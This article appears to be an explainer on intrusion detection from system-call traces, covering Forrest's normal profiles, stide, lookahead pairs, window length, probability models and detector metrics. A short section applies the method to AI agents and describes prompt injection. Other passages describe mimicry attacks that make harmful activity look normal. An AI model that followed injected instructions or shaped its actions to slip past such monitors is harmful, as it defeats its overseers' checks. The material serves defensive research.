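# Intrusion detection from system calls, and its use on AI agents

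## System calls, privileged programs and intrusion detection

Intrusion detection means monitoring a computer or network for signs that someone is breaking in or misusing it. One branch of the field monitors system calls, the requests that running programs make to the operating system. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed recording these requests, building a model of each program's usual requests, and treating departures from the model as possible attacks. Other researchers have since extended the method and looked for ways to evade it. Recently, some have applied it to AI agents, which are language models inside programs that let them run commands, edit files and call tools over many steps.

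### What a trace records

A process is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the disk, the memory and the network connections, which an ordinary process cannot access directly. To open a file or send data, the process has to make a system call. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes system calls as the basic interface between an application and the kernel, and lists more than three hundred of them. Programmers mostly make these calls through small library functions, which often have the same names as the calls.

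System calls are sensible to record because a program that damages the system does so by making them. A process that only does arithmetic in its own memory makes hardly any system calls, and it can't do much to the rest of the machine.

A trace is the recorded list of system calls made by a process and, where stated, by the processes it starts. On Linux the usual tool for producing one is strace. Each line of its output gives the name of a call, its arguments in parentheses and the value that the kernel returned, as Void Linux's *strace* manual explains. A university course page, *Syscalls Used by cp*, shows the output for cp, the Unix copy command, on a file of 1,048,576 bytes. Here it is with some arguments trimmed:

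| Call | Returned value | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `openat("test-file.txt", read-only)` | 3 | The process opens the original. The number 3 stands for this file in later calls. |
| `fstat(3)` | 0 | It looks up the file's size and permissions. Zero means success. |
| `openat("output.txt", write, create)` | 4 | It creates the copy, which gets the number 4. |
| `fstat(4)` | 0 | It looks up the same details for the new, empty file. |
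| `read(3, 131072)` | 131072 | It fetches the first 131,072 bytes of the original. |
| `write(4, 131072)` | 131072 | It writes those bytes to the copy. |
| seven more pairs of `read` and `write` | 131072 each | It copies the rest. |

To model such traces, Forrest and colleagues kept only the names of the system calls, in order, and discarded the arguments and the timing. In such a record, copying a photograph and copying a file of passwords look alike if the files are about the same size.

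The trace of the same command also depends on the software version. On Linux 5.19 or later, cp will probably use a different call, `copy_file_range`, which copies the data inside the kernel. One such call copies the whole file, and a second returns zero because nothing is left. These two calls replace the eight pairs of reads and writes. A model of usual behaviour therefore applies to a particular version of a program on a particular kind of machine, and may become inaccurate after an update.

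### Where to look, and what to look for

System-call monitoring is a form of host monitoring, because the traces come from the computer being protected. The alternative is a separate device on the network that inspects traffic to and from many computers. Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data*, describe the choice as a trade-off between visibility and isolation. A monitor on the host has detailed information about each process's activity, but an intruder who controls the host can mislead the monitor or switch it off. A network device is much harder to tamper with, but it has little or no information about what happens inside the computers.

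Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji later explained in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* why they preferred to monitor the host. They argued that only running code can do damage, and that an attacker will find it harder to forge a program's behaviour than the data that reaches it over the network.

Wherever the monitor runs, it needs a criterion for raising an alarm. There are three main kinds, and an old flaw in a Unix program shows how they differ. *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in a Distributed System* (Ko, 1996) describes rdist, a utility that keeps files identical across several machines. Its server updates a file in six system calls. It creates a temporary file, writes the new contents, closes the file, sets the owner, sets the permissions, and renames the temporary file to replace the old one.

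The flaw was in the step that set the temporary file's permissions. A name in Unix can be a symbolic link, which points to another file, and the system call that sets permissions follows the link. An attacker who replaced the temporary file with a link at the right moment could make rdist change the permissions of any file on the machine. Attackers used this to get a command shell with full administrative powers.

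*Known attack signatures.* The monitor searches for patterns that experts have extracted from earlier attacks. Most of the literature calls this misuse detection, and anti-virus software is a familiar example. Ko quotes a signature that flags a remote login to an account that someone looked up less than five seconds earlier. A signature for the rdist attack would describe replacing the temporary file with a link. If an attack's signature is in the database, the monitor is certain to detect that exact attack, but variants are difficult to cover, and nobody can write a signature for an undiscovered flaw. Signature systems nonetheless dominated practice when Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues surveyed the field, partly because they raise relatively few false alarms.

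A written specification states what a program may do, and the monitor reports everything else. A specification for rdist, for example, might let it change permissions only on files that it created itself. The main attraction of this approach is that whoever writes the rule doesn't need to know about the flaw in rdist. However, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, objected that people make the same sorts of mistakes in a specification as in a program, and that writing one takes specialised knowledge of what the program is for.

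In *anomaly detection*, the monitor raises an alarm when behaviour departs from a model of normal behaviour, called the normal profile. The profile comes from observation, so nobody has to write rules, describe attacks or know the flaws in advance. However, this method raises more false alarms. If an attack is already under way while the monitor is collecting its examples, the profile will also include the attack as normal.

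### From users to privileged programs

Early anomaly detection focused on people's behavior. In 1980, James Anderson suggested that the audit records computers already kept could expose misuse. According to the timeline in *A Historical Perspective*, the US Navy paid the research institute SRI in 1985 to build a prototype called the Intrusion Detection Expert System (IDES), and Dorothy Denning published the general model behind such systems in 1986.

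According to Ko, the successor to IDES kept statistics on each user for features such as login times, processor use and file accesses. It treated each new audit record as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and flagged the record if the point lay too far from the values in the user's profile. The profile changed with the user's habits, so an experienced attacker could avoid being flagged by changing behaviour slowly.

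The more basic difficulty was that people behave erratically. They change jobs and working hours and try new software, and critics often faulted the user-profiling systems for the resulting false alarms. The systems also had to process what was then a large volume of data. Hofmeyr and colleagues cite a figure of 3 to 35 megabytes of audit records per user per day.

Ko, Fink and Levitt proposed monitoring programs instead of users in *Automated detection of vulnerabilities in privileged programs by execution monitoring* (1994). They reasoned that a privileged program may have errors that an attacker can exploit, but its intended behaviour is limited and harmless, so one can specify that behaviour and look for violations. Ko reported on the project page, *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (1995), that a prototype had caught several known attacks instantly. Forrest's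 group kept the focus on privileged programs but replaced the written specification with examples of normal runs.

A privileged process is a running program with more authority than an ordinary user. In Unix, this traditionally means that it runs as root, the account that can do anything on the machine. A process normally has the authority of whoever started it, but the setuid mechanism lets certain programs run as root even when an ordinary user starts them. Hofmeyr and colleagues point out that this control is coarse, since a mail program may need only one or two protected resources but gets access to all of them. The program must then be trusted to use only what it needs, and an error in its code can give an intruder full root authority.

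Forrest and colleagues gave four reasons for watching root processes instead of users, two of which concern danger. Root processes can reach more parts of the system, so a compromised one does more harm. They also receive outside input, especially those that listen on a network port (a numbered address at which a program accepts connections), so they form a natural boundary between the machine and the people probing it.

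The remaining reasons concern whether normal behaviour can be modelled at all. A root process usually performs one specific job, so its range of behaviour is limited, whereas a user may do almost anything. A root process's behaviour is also relatively stable over time. A print server, for example, does roughly the same things from one month to the next.

A program is worth monitoring if it is dangerous, and it can be monitored with a normal profile if its behaviour is narrow and stable. These properties are separate, but the Unix servers of the 1990s happened to have both. The evidence in 1996 was thin. Most of the data came from the mail server sendmail, with some from the printing program lpr, and the extension to other privileged programs was presented as a conjecture.

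Monitoring only privileged programs also misses an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because every root process handles the intruder as a legitimate user. It won't detect someone who breaks the rules without involving a privileged program either. Forrest's group thought user profiles might still be useful against stolen passwords.

### The two premises

The method rests on two assumptions about programs, which Forrest and colleagues state explicitly.

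1. During normal operation, the sequence of system calls that a program makes is locally consistent.
2. When someone exploits a security hole in the program, it makes some unusual short sequences of calls.

The word "locally" matters in the first premise because a full run of any fairly complex program will probably produce a sequence of calls that nobody has recorded before. Short sequences of consecutive calls vary much less, since most programs' code doesn't change and the calls sit at fixed places within it. Branches in the code change the overall order of calls without necessarily adding much variation at short range. It is therefore reasonable to compare traces through a window, which is a fixed number of consecutive calls examined together.

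In support of the second premise, the paper gives three ways an attack might show itself. A break-in attempt may push the program into an error state that it seldom enters. The attacker may replace part of the running code, and the new code would probably make calls in a different order. A successful intruder will also very likely need to start a new process to use the access, which requires a system call.

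The two can fail separately. The monitor raises false alarms if normal behaviour isn't consistent, and it misses attacks that produce no unusual calls. The rdist attack seems to be one that it would miss. It exploits a race condition, which means the attacker acts in the brief interval between two of the program's steps, and rdist itself can make its usual six calls while being exploited. Forrest's group said in 1996 that they did not expect to detect attacks of this type. Their later retrospective lists race conditions among the detectable attacks, but it assumes that the attack makes the program follow a path it doesn't normally take. Whether the monitor can detect a race condition attack therefore seems to depend on the particular attack.

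Hofmeyr and colleagues distinguish normal behaviour from legal behaviour. A program that runs out of disk space may execute error-handling code that its programmers wrote for that situation. This behaviour is legal but abnormal, and they want the monitor to report it. An alarm from an anomaly detector therefore means that something unusual has happened, and a person or another program still has to find out whether it was an attack.

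### Measuring a detector

A detector's quality depends on how often it catches attacks and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 traces, 20 of which come from attacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, which in this example is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 18 out of 67, or about 27%. Nearly three in four alarms are therefore false, even with a false-positive rate of only 5%.

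Many detectors give each trace a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless trace, with ties counting as half. For example, suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless traces score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an attack and a harmless trace, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but precision (the fraction of alarms that are real attacks) does, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false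 alarms when attacks are rare.

### AI agents

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes modern AI agents as having authority equivalent to a full user shell, so they can do whatever the user could do by typing commands. King and colleagues record the system calls of tool processes. A tool process is a process started to carry out an agent's action, such as a shell command or a tool server (a program that offers the agent extra functions).

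Prompt injection means placing text in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows someone else's instructions. The text may be in a document, a web page or a file that the agent uses as memory between sessions. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists prompt injection among the novel risks of agent systems, separate from the vulnerabilities they share with other software. An agent that follows the injected instructions can keep running its ordinary code and tools, so it is uncertain whether its system calls will look unusual.

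## Normal behaviour as a list of short call sequences

The simplest normal profile is a list of the short patterns of system calls that a program has produced in ordinary use. To check a new trace, the monitor looks up each of its patterns in the list and counts the ones it can't find. The method needs no probabilities or knowledge of the program's purpose. Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico developed this method, storing pairs of calls in 1996 and switching to whole sequences by 1998.

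### Lookahead pairs

A lookahead pair consists of a call, a later call, and the number of positions from one to the other. To build the profile, the software goes through a normal trace and notes, for each call, which call comes one position later, which comes two positions later, and so on up to a limit *k*. The window therefore covers *k* + 1 calls. Forrest and colleagues illustrate this with *k* = 3 and a trace of eight calls:

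`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

(Here `mmap` maps a file or a block of memory into the process's own memory, and `getrlimit` looks up how much of some resource the process may use.) After the first `open` come `read`, `mmap` and `mmap`. After the second come `getrlimit`, `mmap` and `close`. The profile merges the two cases into one row, and does the same for every other call that occurs more than once:

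| Call | One position later | Two positions later | Three positions later |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open` | `read`, `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `mmap`, `close` |
| `read` | `mmap` | `mmap` | `open` |
| `mmap` | `mmap`, `open`, `close` | `open`, `getrlimit` | `getrlimit`, `mmap` |
| `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `close` | |
| `close` | | | |

The monitor then splits a new trace into pairs in the same way and looks each one up. Suppose the new trace has `open` as its fourth call instead of `mmap`:

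`open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

The changed call belongs to six pairs, three with the calls before it and three with the calls after it. Two of these pairs are in the profile anyway, since the normal trace also has an `open` directly after an `mmap`, and an `mmap` three positions after an `open`. The other four are mismatches:

- `open` three positions after `open`
- `open` two positions after `read`
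- `open` directly after `open`
- `getrlimit` two positions after `open`

To express this as a percentage, one needs the total number of pairs. In a trace of *L* calls, each of the first *L* − *k* calls has *k* later calls within reach. The last *k* calls have fewer, namely *k* − 1, *k* − 2 and so on down to zero. The total is

*k*(*L* − *k*) + (*k* − 1) + (*k* − 2) + … + 1 = *k*(*L* − *k*) + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 = *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2).

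With *L* = 8 and *k* = 3 this gives 3 × 6 = 18 pairs, so four mismatches make 22%.

The percentages are much smaller in realistic traces, because one changed call can cause at most 2*k* mismatches, however long the trace is. With *k* = 5 and a trace of 1,000 calls, that is at most 10 out of 4,985 pairs, or 0.2%.

### The sendmail experiment

The main test in 1996 was on the mail server sendmail, a fairly hard case because it is large and does many things. Forrest's group wrote 112 artificial messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as they could think of. The messages ranged from one line to 300,000 bytes, some went out in bursts of up to 20, and some contained compressed or encrypted data. Others tested forwarding, bounced mail and automatic vacation replies. The messages produced a trace of over 1.5 million system calls.

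With a window of six calls, the sendmail profile had only about 1,500 entries, each recording one pair of calls at one distance. Almost all of them appeared within the first 3,000 calls of a run. The group had expected much more variation. A small profile is easy to store and check. More importantly, it leaves many patterns that would count as abnormal. If sendmail had produced every possible pattern during normal use, the monitor could never have raised an alarm.

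As a first check, the group compared traces of other programs with sendmail's profile. The mismatches ranged from 4.8% of pairs for a web server to 32.1% for a detailed file listing with `ls -l`. They then recorded several attacks and one ordinary malfunction, comparing each trace with the profile of the program concerned. These are the results for a window of six:

| Trace | What happens | Mismatches | Share of pairs |
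|---|---|---|---|
| sunsendmailcp | A local user makes sendmail append a message to a protected file, which can give root access. | 95 | 4.1% |
| syslog, four runs | An overlong log message overwrites part of the running sendmail with the attacker's code. | 137 to 470 | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| decode | Mail to an old alias, "decode", overwrites files that any user may change. | 24 | 0.3% |
| lprcp | The printing program lpr reuses names for its queue files, and the attacker exploits this to overwrite a file. | 12 | 1.4% |
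| sm565a | An attack on sendmail fails because of a patch. | 36 | 0.4% |
| sm5x | Another attack fails for the same reason. | 157 | 1.7% |
| Forwarding loop | Two accounts forward mail to each other endlessly. Nobody is attacking. | 58 | 1.8% |

Every abnormal trace produced mismatches, but the percentage for decode was lower than for either failed attack and about a sixth of that for the forwarding loop. An operator who set a threshold low enough to catch decode would also get an alarm for every misconfigured mail account that caused such a loop. Forrest's group didn't set a threshold, and argued that any mismatch was significant in principle because the profile covered most normal variations.

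However, the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. The group built the profile by sending normal messages and adding each new pattern that appeared, so the final profile had no mismatches with normal mail by construction.

They also expected the monitor to miss some attacks, including the race conditions and stolen passwords discussed above. Because the profile doesn't record arguments, an attack that changes only the arguments of the usual calls causes no mismatch.

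### Storing whole sequences

In the 1998 version, Hofmeyr and colleagues stored every distinct sequence of a fixed length instead of splitting sequences into pairs. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) refers to this method as stide, short for "sequence time-delay embedding", and most of the later literature uses that name.

Hofmeyr and colleagues give an example with a window of three calls and the normal trace `open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap`. The window has five positions. The last contains the same calls as the first, so the profile has four entries. If the sixth call changes from `read` to `mmap`, two of the five windows are new, `mmap, open, mmap` and `open, mmap, mmap`.

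Counting such mismatches over a whole trace is awkward for servers, which may run for months. A raw count keeps growing, and a percentage dilutes a short attack in a mass of ordinary activity. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore measured how different the strangest window was from anything in the profile. They used the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions in which two sequences of the same length differ. The monitor finds the closest stored sequence for each new window and takes the distance to it:

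*d*<sub>min</sub>(*i*) = the smallest distance between window *i* and any stored sequence.

The trace's score is its largest *d*<sub>min</sub> divided by the window length. In the example, each of the two new windows differs from its nearest stored sequence in one position, so the score is 1/3.

With a window of ten, the profile of sendmail contained 1,318 sequences and took up 9,085 bytes. Most of the successful attacks scored between 0.5 and 0.7, meaning at least one window differed from every stored sequence in five to seven of its ten positions. The decode attack again produced the weakest signal, with only 7 mismatches and a score of 0.2 in its lowest run.

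The researchers admitted that they had no theoretical justification for the distance and judged it by its results. Measuring it means searching the whole profile for the nearest sequence, whereas finding an exact match for a window of ten takes at most nine comparisons, because the profile stores its sequences as trees. The extra work is tolerable as long as mismatches are rare.

Hofmeyr and colleagues also noticed that the mismatches in attack traces came in bursts. Warrender and colleagues based their alarm on these bursts instead of the distance. At each point in the trace, their monitor counts the mismatches among the 20 most recent windows, called the locality frame count. It raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold, which the operator can set from 1 to 20. Some of the clustering occurs because the windows overlap. With a window of six, one unusual call appears in six consecutive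 windows and can cause six mismatches. An operator who wants to ignore single unusual calls therefore needs a threshold above six.

### How the two kinds of profile generalise

Both kinds of profile accept some behaviour that nobody has recorded. A whole-sequence profile accepts any trace in which every window is in the profile, even if the trace joins pieces of different runs in a way the program's code would never allow. A lookahead-pair profile can also accept new windows.

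Suppose a program's normal runs contain only these three sequences, and the window is three calls long:

- `open, read, write`
- `fstat, read, close`
- `open, write, close`

Now the program makes the calls `open, read, close`. Stide reports a mismatch because this sequence isn't in the whole-sequence profile. The lookahead method accepts the sequence because all three of its pairs are in the lookahead profile. In the first normal sequence `read` comes directly after `open`, in the second `close` comes directly after `read`, and in the third `close` comes two positions after `open`.

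With the same training data and window length, lookahead pairs never flag a window that stide accepts, because a profile that contains a whole sequence also contains all its pairs. Lookahead pairs should therefore produce fewer false alarms than stide, or at most as many, but they may miss more attacks.

Most later researchers used whole sequences, and Warrender and colleagues wrote that these had given better discrimination. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, objected that nobody had compared the two methods directly. They did so on the New Mexico group's published recordings. For named, a server that translates internet names into numerical addresses, they trained both methods on 21 days of normal activity and tested them on another 12 days. The false alarms per day were:

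| Window | Lookahead pairs | Whole sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 9.07 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 34.24 |
| 32 | 7.11 | 1,534.08 |

The gap depended on the program. On the screen-locking program xlock, lookahead pairs also had less than a tenth of the false alarms. On sendmail, they had somewhat less than half when the windows were long enough to detect attacks. Inoue and Somayaji attributed the modest difference on lpr to a small training set from many different machines.

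The lookahead profile raises fewer false alarms because it generalises more, but the relationship isn't proportional. For `named` with a window of six, the whole-sequence profile accepts 958 sequences, while the lookahead profile accepts about 9.4 million by Inoue and Somayaji's count. That is nearly 10,000 times as many, yet the false alarms fell by a factor of only about 35. Inoue and Somayaji said they couldn't fully explain this.

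They concluded that lookahead pairs are the better model for intrusion detection. A low false alarm rate alone is weak support for that conclusion, since a monitor that accepts everything raises no false alarms. Their evidence that lookahead pairs still catch the attacks came mainly from the earlier New Mexico experiments, which had found similar detection with windows of six to ten calls. They also accepted that lookahead pairs are more vulnerable to mimicry, in which an attacker makes harmful activity look normal.

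The same study tested another way of generalising, which kept a long window but compared only a random selection of its positions. With ten positions out of 32, whole sequences produced about 16 false alarms a day on `named`, down from 1,534, and lookahead pairs produced about three, down from about seven.

### Why windows of six calls

A longer window makes the profile larger and each check slower, which is a reason to use the shortest one that works. Hofmeyr and colleagues tried every length from 2 to 30 calls. They could not detect the decode attack with a window shorter than six, and beyond six the length made little difference to the scores. They concluded that six or slightly more was best, and used ten to leave a margin. Six became a common choice, and *SCADS* (2021), a detector for cloud systems, still uses it. The review *NLP Methods in Host-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022)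 lists several later detectors that combine sliding windows with Hamming distance or similar measures.

For some years it was unclear why six should be the right number. Tan and Maxion, in *Why 6?* (2002), explained it using minimal foreign sequences, which never occur in the normal data although every shorter piece of them does. *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, by Li and Das, gives an example with letters in place of calls. If the normal trace is *abc* and the new trace is *abaa*, then *ba* and *aa* are minimal foreign sequences, because *a* and *b* each occur in the normal trace but these pairs don't. The sequence *aba* is also foreign, but it isn't minimal because it contains *ba*. Detecting the anomaly in the new trace therefore requires a window of at least two letters.

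Stide can detect an attack only if its window is at least as long as the shortest minimal foreign sequence in the attack's trace. With a shorter window, every sequence stide checks also appears in the normal data.

Tan and Maxion tested this on artificial data. They generated a training stream of a million symbols that mostly repeated the numbers 1 to 8 in order, with occasional deviations. They inserted a single minimal foreign sequence, between two and nine symbols long, into each test stream and ran stide with windows from 2 to 15. Stide found the inserted sequence whenever the window was at least as long as the sequence, and never otherwise. A second detector, which used the probability of each symbol given the ones before it, found the sequences at every window length because they were made up of rare pieces.

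They then went back to the New Mexico recordings. One of the two decode traces contained exactly one minimal foreign sequence:

`fork, connect, close, close, connect, open`

In one recording of the decode attack, the shortest call sequence absent from the normal data was six calls long. Every other attack trace contained a shorter one, and in the second decode recording the shortest was two calls. The number six therefore came from a single recording, and a shorter window would have been enough if the researchers had left that recording out or joined it to the other decode recording.

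Lee and Xiang had earlier suggested a different explanation based on conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next call is, given the calls before it. In the New Mexico sendmail data, it drops to very small values at a sequence length of about six or seven. Tan and Maxion calculated it for completely random data and got a very similar curve, with the drop again at six. Random data contain no structure for a detector to learn, so the drop is poor evidence for any particular window length.

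Tan and Maxion's result explains why a window of six calls worked in the past, but it doesn't help much in choosing a window length for a new system. Minimal foreign sequences occur only in the traces under test, so the operator can't work out their length from normal data. An attacker might also be able to construct an attack whose foreign sequences are all longer than the window.

Tan and Maxion also knew of no analysis showing that the attack in the decode recording had caused the six-call sequence. The sequence may have been harmless behaviour that was missing from the training data, in which case the best-known argument for a window of six rests on a false alarm.

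### Convergence, and differences between sites

A list of normal sequences is useful only if it eventually stops growing. The artificial sendmail messages couldn't show whether it would, because real users may do things the researchers hadn't thought of. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore recorded everyday use of lpr at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covering 2,766 print jobs on 77 machines over two weeks.

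They needed some assurance that nobody was attacking lpr in the meantime. The only attack on it they knew of, lprcp, requires about 1,000 print jobs in quick succession, and the system never handled more than 200 in a day, which ruled lprcp out. No such check is possible for an attack that nobody has discovered yet.

With windows of six or ten calls, the profile grew quickly at first and hardly at all after about 1,000 jobs. Profiles with longer windows took more jobs to fill. Warrender and colleagues, who used a wider range of programs, found that growth was also uneven. Many traces might add nothing, and then several new sequences would appear close together, because one change in the order of calls affects several overlapping windows. They stopped training once a program was adding, on average, less than one new sequence per ten traces.

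The MIT recordings also gave a first estimate of false alarms. Hofmeyr and colleagues repeatedly built a profile from up to 700 randomly chosen jobs and tested it on the rest. They set the threshold so that the monitor still caught lprcp. The lowest false alarm rate was about one per 100 jobs, or two a day for the whole laboratory. Doubling the profile's training set halved the rate. The false alarms they investigated all had unusual causes, such as a print job so large that lpr ran out of disk space for its log. The researchers were cautious about these figures, which came from one program and one attack.

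They also recorded lpr on a single machine at the University of New Mexico, with the same version of the program and the same operating system as at MIT. With a window of six, the two profiles had only 141 sequences in common, which was 40% of the New Mexico profile and 29% of the MIT profile. Even so, they detected the lprcp attack almost identically. The New Mexico profile flagged 16 distinct sequences in the attack, and the MIT profile flagged the same 16 and one more.

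Later tests also found that normal behaviour varies between machines. Forrest and colleagues report in their retrospective that, in tests with pH, a system that slows down suspicious processes, the same programs on three machines with the same operating system version differed in 22% to 25% of their lookahead pairs on average. They attribute such differences to configuration, environment and patterns of use, and regard them as an advantage, since an attacker who has the program's source code still doesn't know what is normal on a particular machine. But the differences also make more work for operators, because each site has to collect its own profile. A software maker can't supply one profile with the program, since most of MIT's normal sequences, for example, would have been mismatches against the New Mexico profile.

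## Normal behaviour as a probability for the next call

A list of normal sequences doesn't record how often the program has produced each one. A probability model keeps more of this information by estimating how likely each system call is, given the calls before it. The monitor raises an alarm when a trace is too unlikely. Researchers hoped that a more accurate model would mean fewer false alarms. Forrest and colleagues explain in their retrospective that they had left out probabilities because they wanted a method light enough to check every running program in real time.

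### From probabilities to a score

For a trace of *L* calls, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>L</sub>, the probability of the whole trace is a product with one factor per call:

*p*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>L</sub>) = ∏ *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one call given all the earlier ones. The factorisation holds for any sequence. Estimating the factors is the difficult part.

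The product shrinks as a trace gets longer, since nearly every factor is below 1, and a long harmless trace would look more suspicious than a short one. The usual anomaly score therefore takes the logarithm of each factor, averages over the calls and reverses the sign:

score = −(1/*L*) ∑ log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits per call. A call with probability 1/2 contributes one bit, and a call with probability 1/4 contributes two.

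Suppose a model gives the three calls of a short trace the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. They contribute 0.15, 0.32 and 0.15 bits, so the score is about 0.21 bits per call. If the model instead gives the last call a probability of 0.01, that call contributes 6.64 bits and the score rises to about 2.37 bits per call.

Like the percentage of mismatches, the average barely changes when a long trace contains only a few unusual calls. If 999 calls in a trace each have probability 0.9 and one has probability 0.01, the score is 0.158, compared with 0.152 if all 1,000 had probability 0.9. To detect a short attack in a long trace, the monitor has to score short stretches separately or look at individual calls.

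A Markov chain is the simplest way to estimate the factors. It assumes that the next call depends only on the last one, or the last few, and the software estimates the probabilities by counting. If `read` came next after 90 of 100 `open` calls, its estimated probability after `open` is 0.9. Counting works badly for longer contexts. A program that uses 40 different calls has about 102 million possible contexts of five calls, and most of them will never occur in the training data. A pure count also gives anything new a probability of zero, which makes the score infinite, so the monitor again works like a yes-or-no list. More elaborate models are designed to give sensible probabilities in unrecorded contexts.

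### Rules that predict a missing call

One way to cover more contexts is to ignore most of the calls in them. In *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997), Lee, Stolfo and Chan applied a rule-learning program, RIPPER, to the New Mexico recordings of sendmail. They hid one call in each normal window and had RIPPER learn rules for predicting it from the others. One rule was that if the third call is `lstat` and the fourth is `write`, the seventh is `stat`. (Both `lstat` and `stat` look up a file's details.) The rule applies whatever the other calls in the window are.

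Each rule has a confidence, the share of matching training windows in which its prediction was right. Confidence is a rough estimate of a conditional probability. The example rule was right in 12 cases out of 12, so its confidence is 1. When a new trace breaks a rule, the monitor adds 100 times the rule's confidence to the trace's score, and at the end it divides the total by the number of windows.

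The group trained on 80% of the normal traces and tested on the rest, together with the attacks. Lee and Stolfo (1998), in *Data Mining Approaches for Intrusion Detection*, reported these scores:

| Call to predict | Normal sendmail | Lowest-scoring attack trace |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of 7 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Last of 7 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Middle of 11 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Last of 11 | 5.7 | 9.4 |

Decode was the lowest-scoring attack every time, as it had been with the lists. Predicting the last of seven calls failed outright, because normal mail scored higher than decode. Lee and Stolfo suggested that normal traces have no stable patterns at the sixth or seventh position. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the window slides along the trace and nearly every call occupies each position in turn. Chance may have played a part, because the results of the two weakest versions, the last of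 seven and the middle of eleven, varied unusually widely when Lee and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times with different training data.

They also trained RIPPER on labelled examples of normal and abnormal windows. RIPPER writes rules only for the rarer class, so by changing the proportions they could get rules that described either normal behaviour or attacks. They tested both sets of rules on sm565a, a failed attack that was not in the training data. The rules for normal behaviour were much better at exposing this new attack. With windows of 11 calls, those rules marked 11.7% of the trace's regions as abnormal, compared with 1.0% for normal mail. The rules for attacks marked only 1.1% of the trace's regions, compared with 0.2% for normal mail.

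The rule sets were also small, with 200 to 280 rules of two or three conditions each, compared with about 1,500 entries in the 1996 profile. But each experiment had only one normal score to compare with the attacks, so the results give no false-positive rate.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model (HMM) assumes that the program is always in one of a fixed number of states, which the monitor can't observe directly. Each state has one set of probabilities for the call that the program makes and another for the state it moves to next. One state might correspond to copying data, with `read` and `write` both likely, and another to starting up. Nobody has to define these states, because the training software starts with random probabilities and repeatedly adjusts them to make the normal traces more likely. Because the program moves between states as it runs, an HMM can represent a program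 that behaves differently at the beginning and end of a run.

Warrender and colleagues gave each HMM roughly as many states as the program had distinct system calls, which was about 40 for most programs. With *S* states and *S* calls, the model needs about 2*S*<sup>2</sup> probabilities, or 3,200 for *S* = 40. The computation in each training pass grows with the length of the traces times *S*<sup>2</sup>. Training on their largest data set took about two months, while the other methods they tested took a few hours.

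The printing program lpr was also a problem for HMMs, because its traces differ mainly in the number of `read` and `write` pairs, which depends on the length of the document. HMMs with random starting values used most of their states to model document length and became worse at recognising the attack. Warrender's group got better results by setting up a loop of one `read` state and one `write` state before training, which left the other states free for the rest of the program. Setting up the loop requires knowing what the program does, and learning from traces was attractive partly because it didn't need this knowledge.

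The monitor checked a new trace one call at a time. It followed every path through the model's states that could have produced the trace so far, and flagged a call if all the remaining paths required a transition or an output with a probability below a threshold. Because it didn't average over the calls, it could flag a single strange call however long the trace was.

HMMs can also generalise to normal variations missing from the training data. If a program made the same call one, three and four times in a row during training, an HMM will probably accept two in a row, whereas checking against a list of whole sequences will produce mismatches. In the New Mexico data, mismatches of this kind were always false alarms.

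### The 1999 comparison

By 1999 several groups had proposed models and tested them on small sets of mostly artificial traces. Warrender and colleagues compared four methods on the same, larger collection, much of it recorded during ordinary use:

| Program | Normal traces | System calls in them | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| lpr at MIT | 2,703 | 2,926,304 | Symbolic links, 1,001 print jobs |
| lpr at New Mexico | 4,298 | 2,027,468 | The same |
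| named | 27 | 9,230,572 | Buffer overflow |
| xlock | 72 | 16,937,816 | Buffer overflow |
| login | 12 | 8,894 | Trojan version with a back door |
| ps | 24 | 6,144 | Trojan version with a back door |
| inetd | 3 | 541 | Exhausting network connections |
| stide itself | 13,726 | 15,618,237 | Exhausting memory |
| sendmail | 71,760 | 44,500,219 | None, used only for false alarms |

(In a buffer overflow, the attacker sends more data than the program has reserved space for, and the excess overwrites other parts of its memory.)

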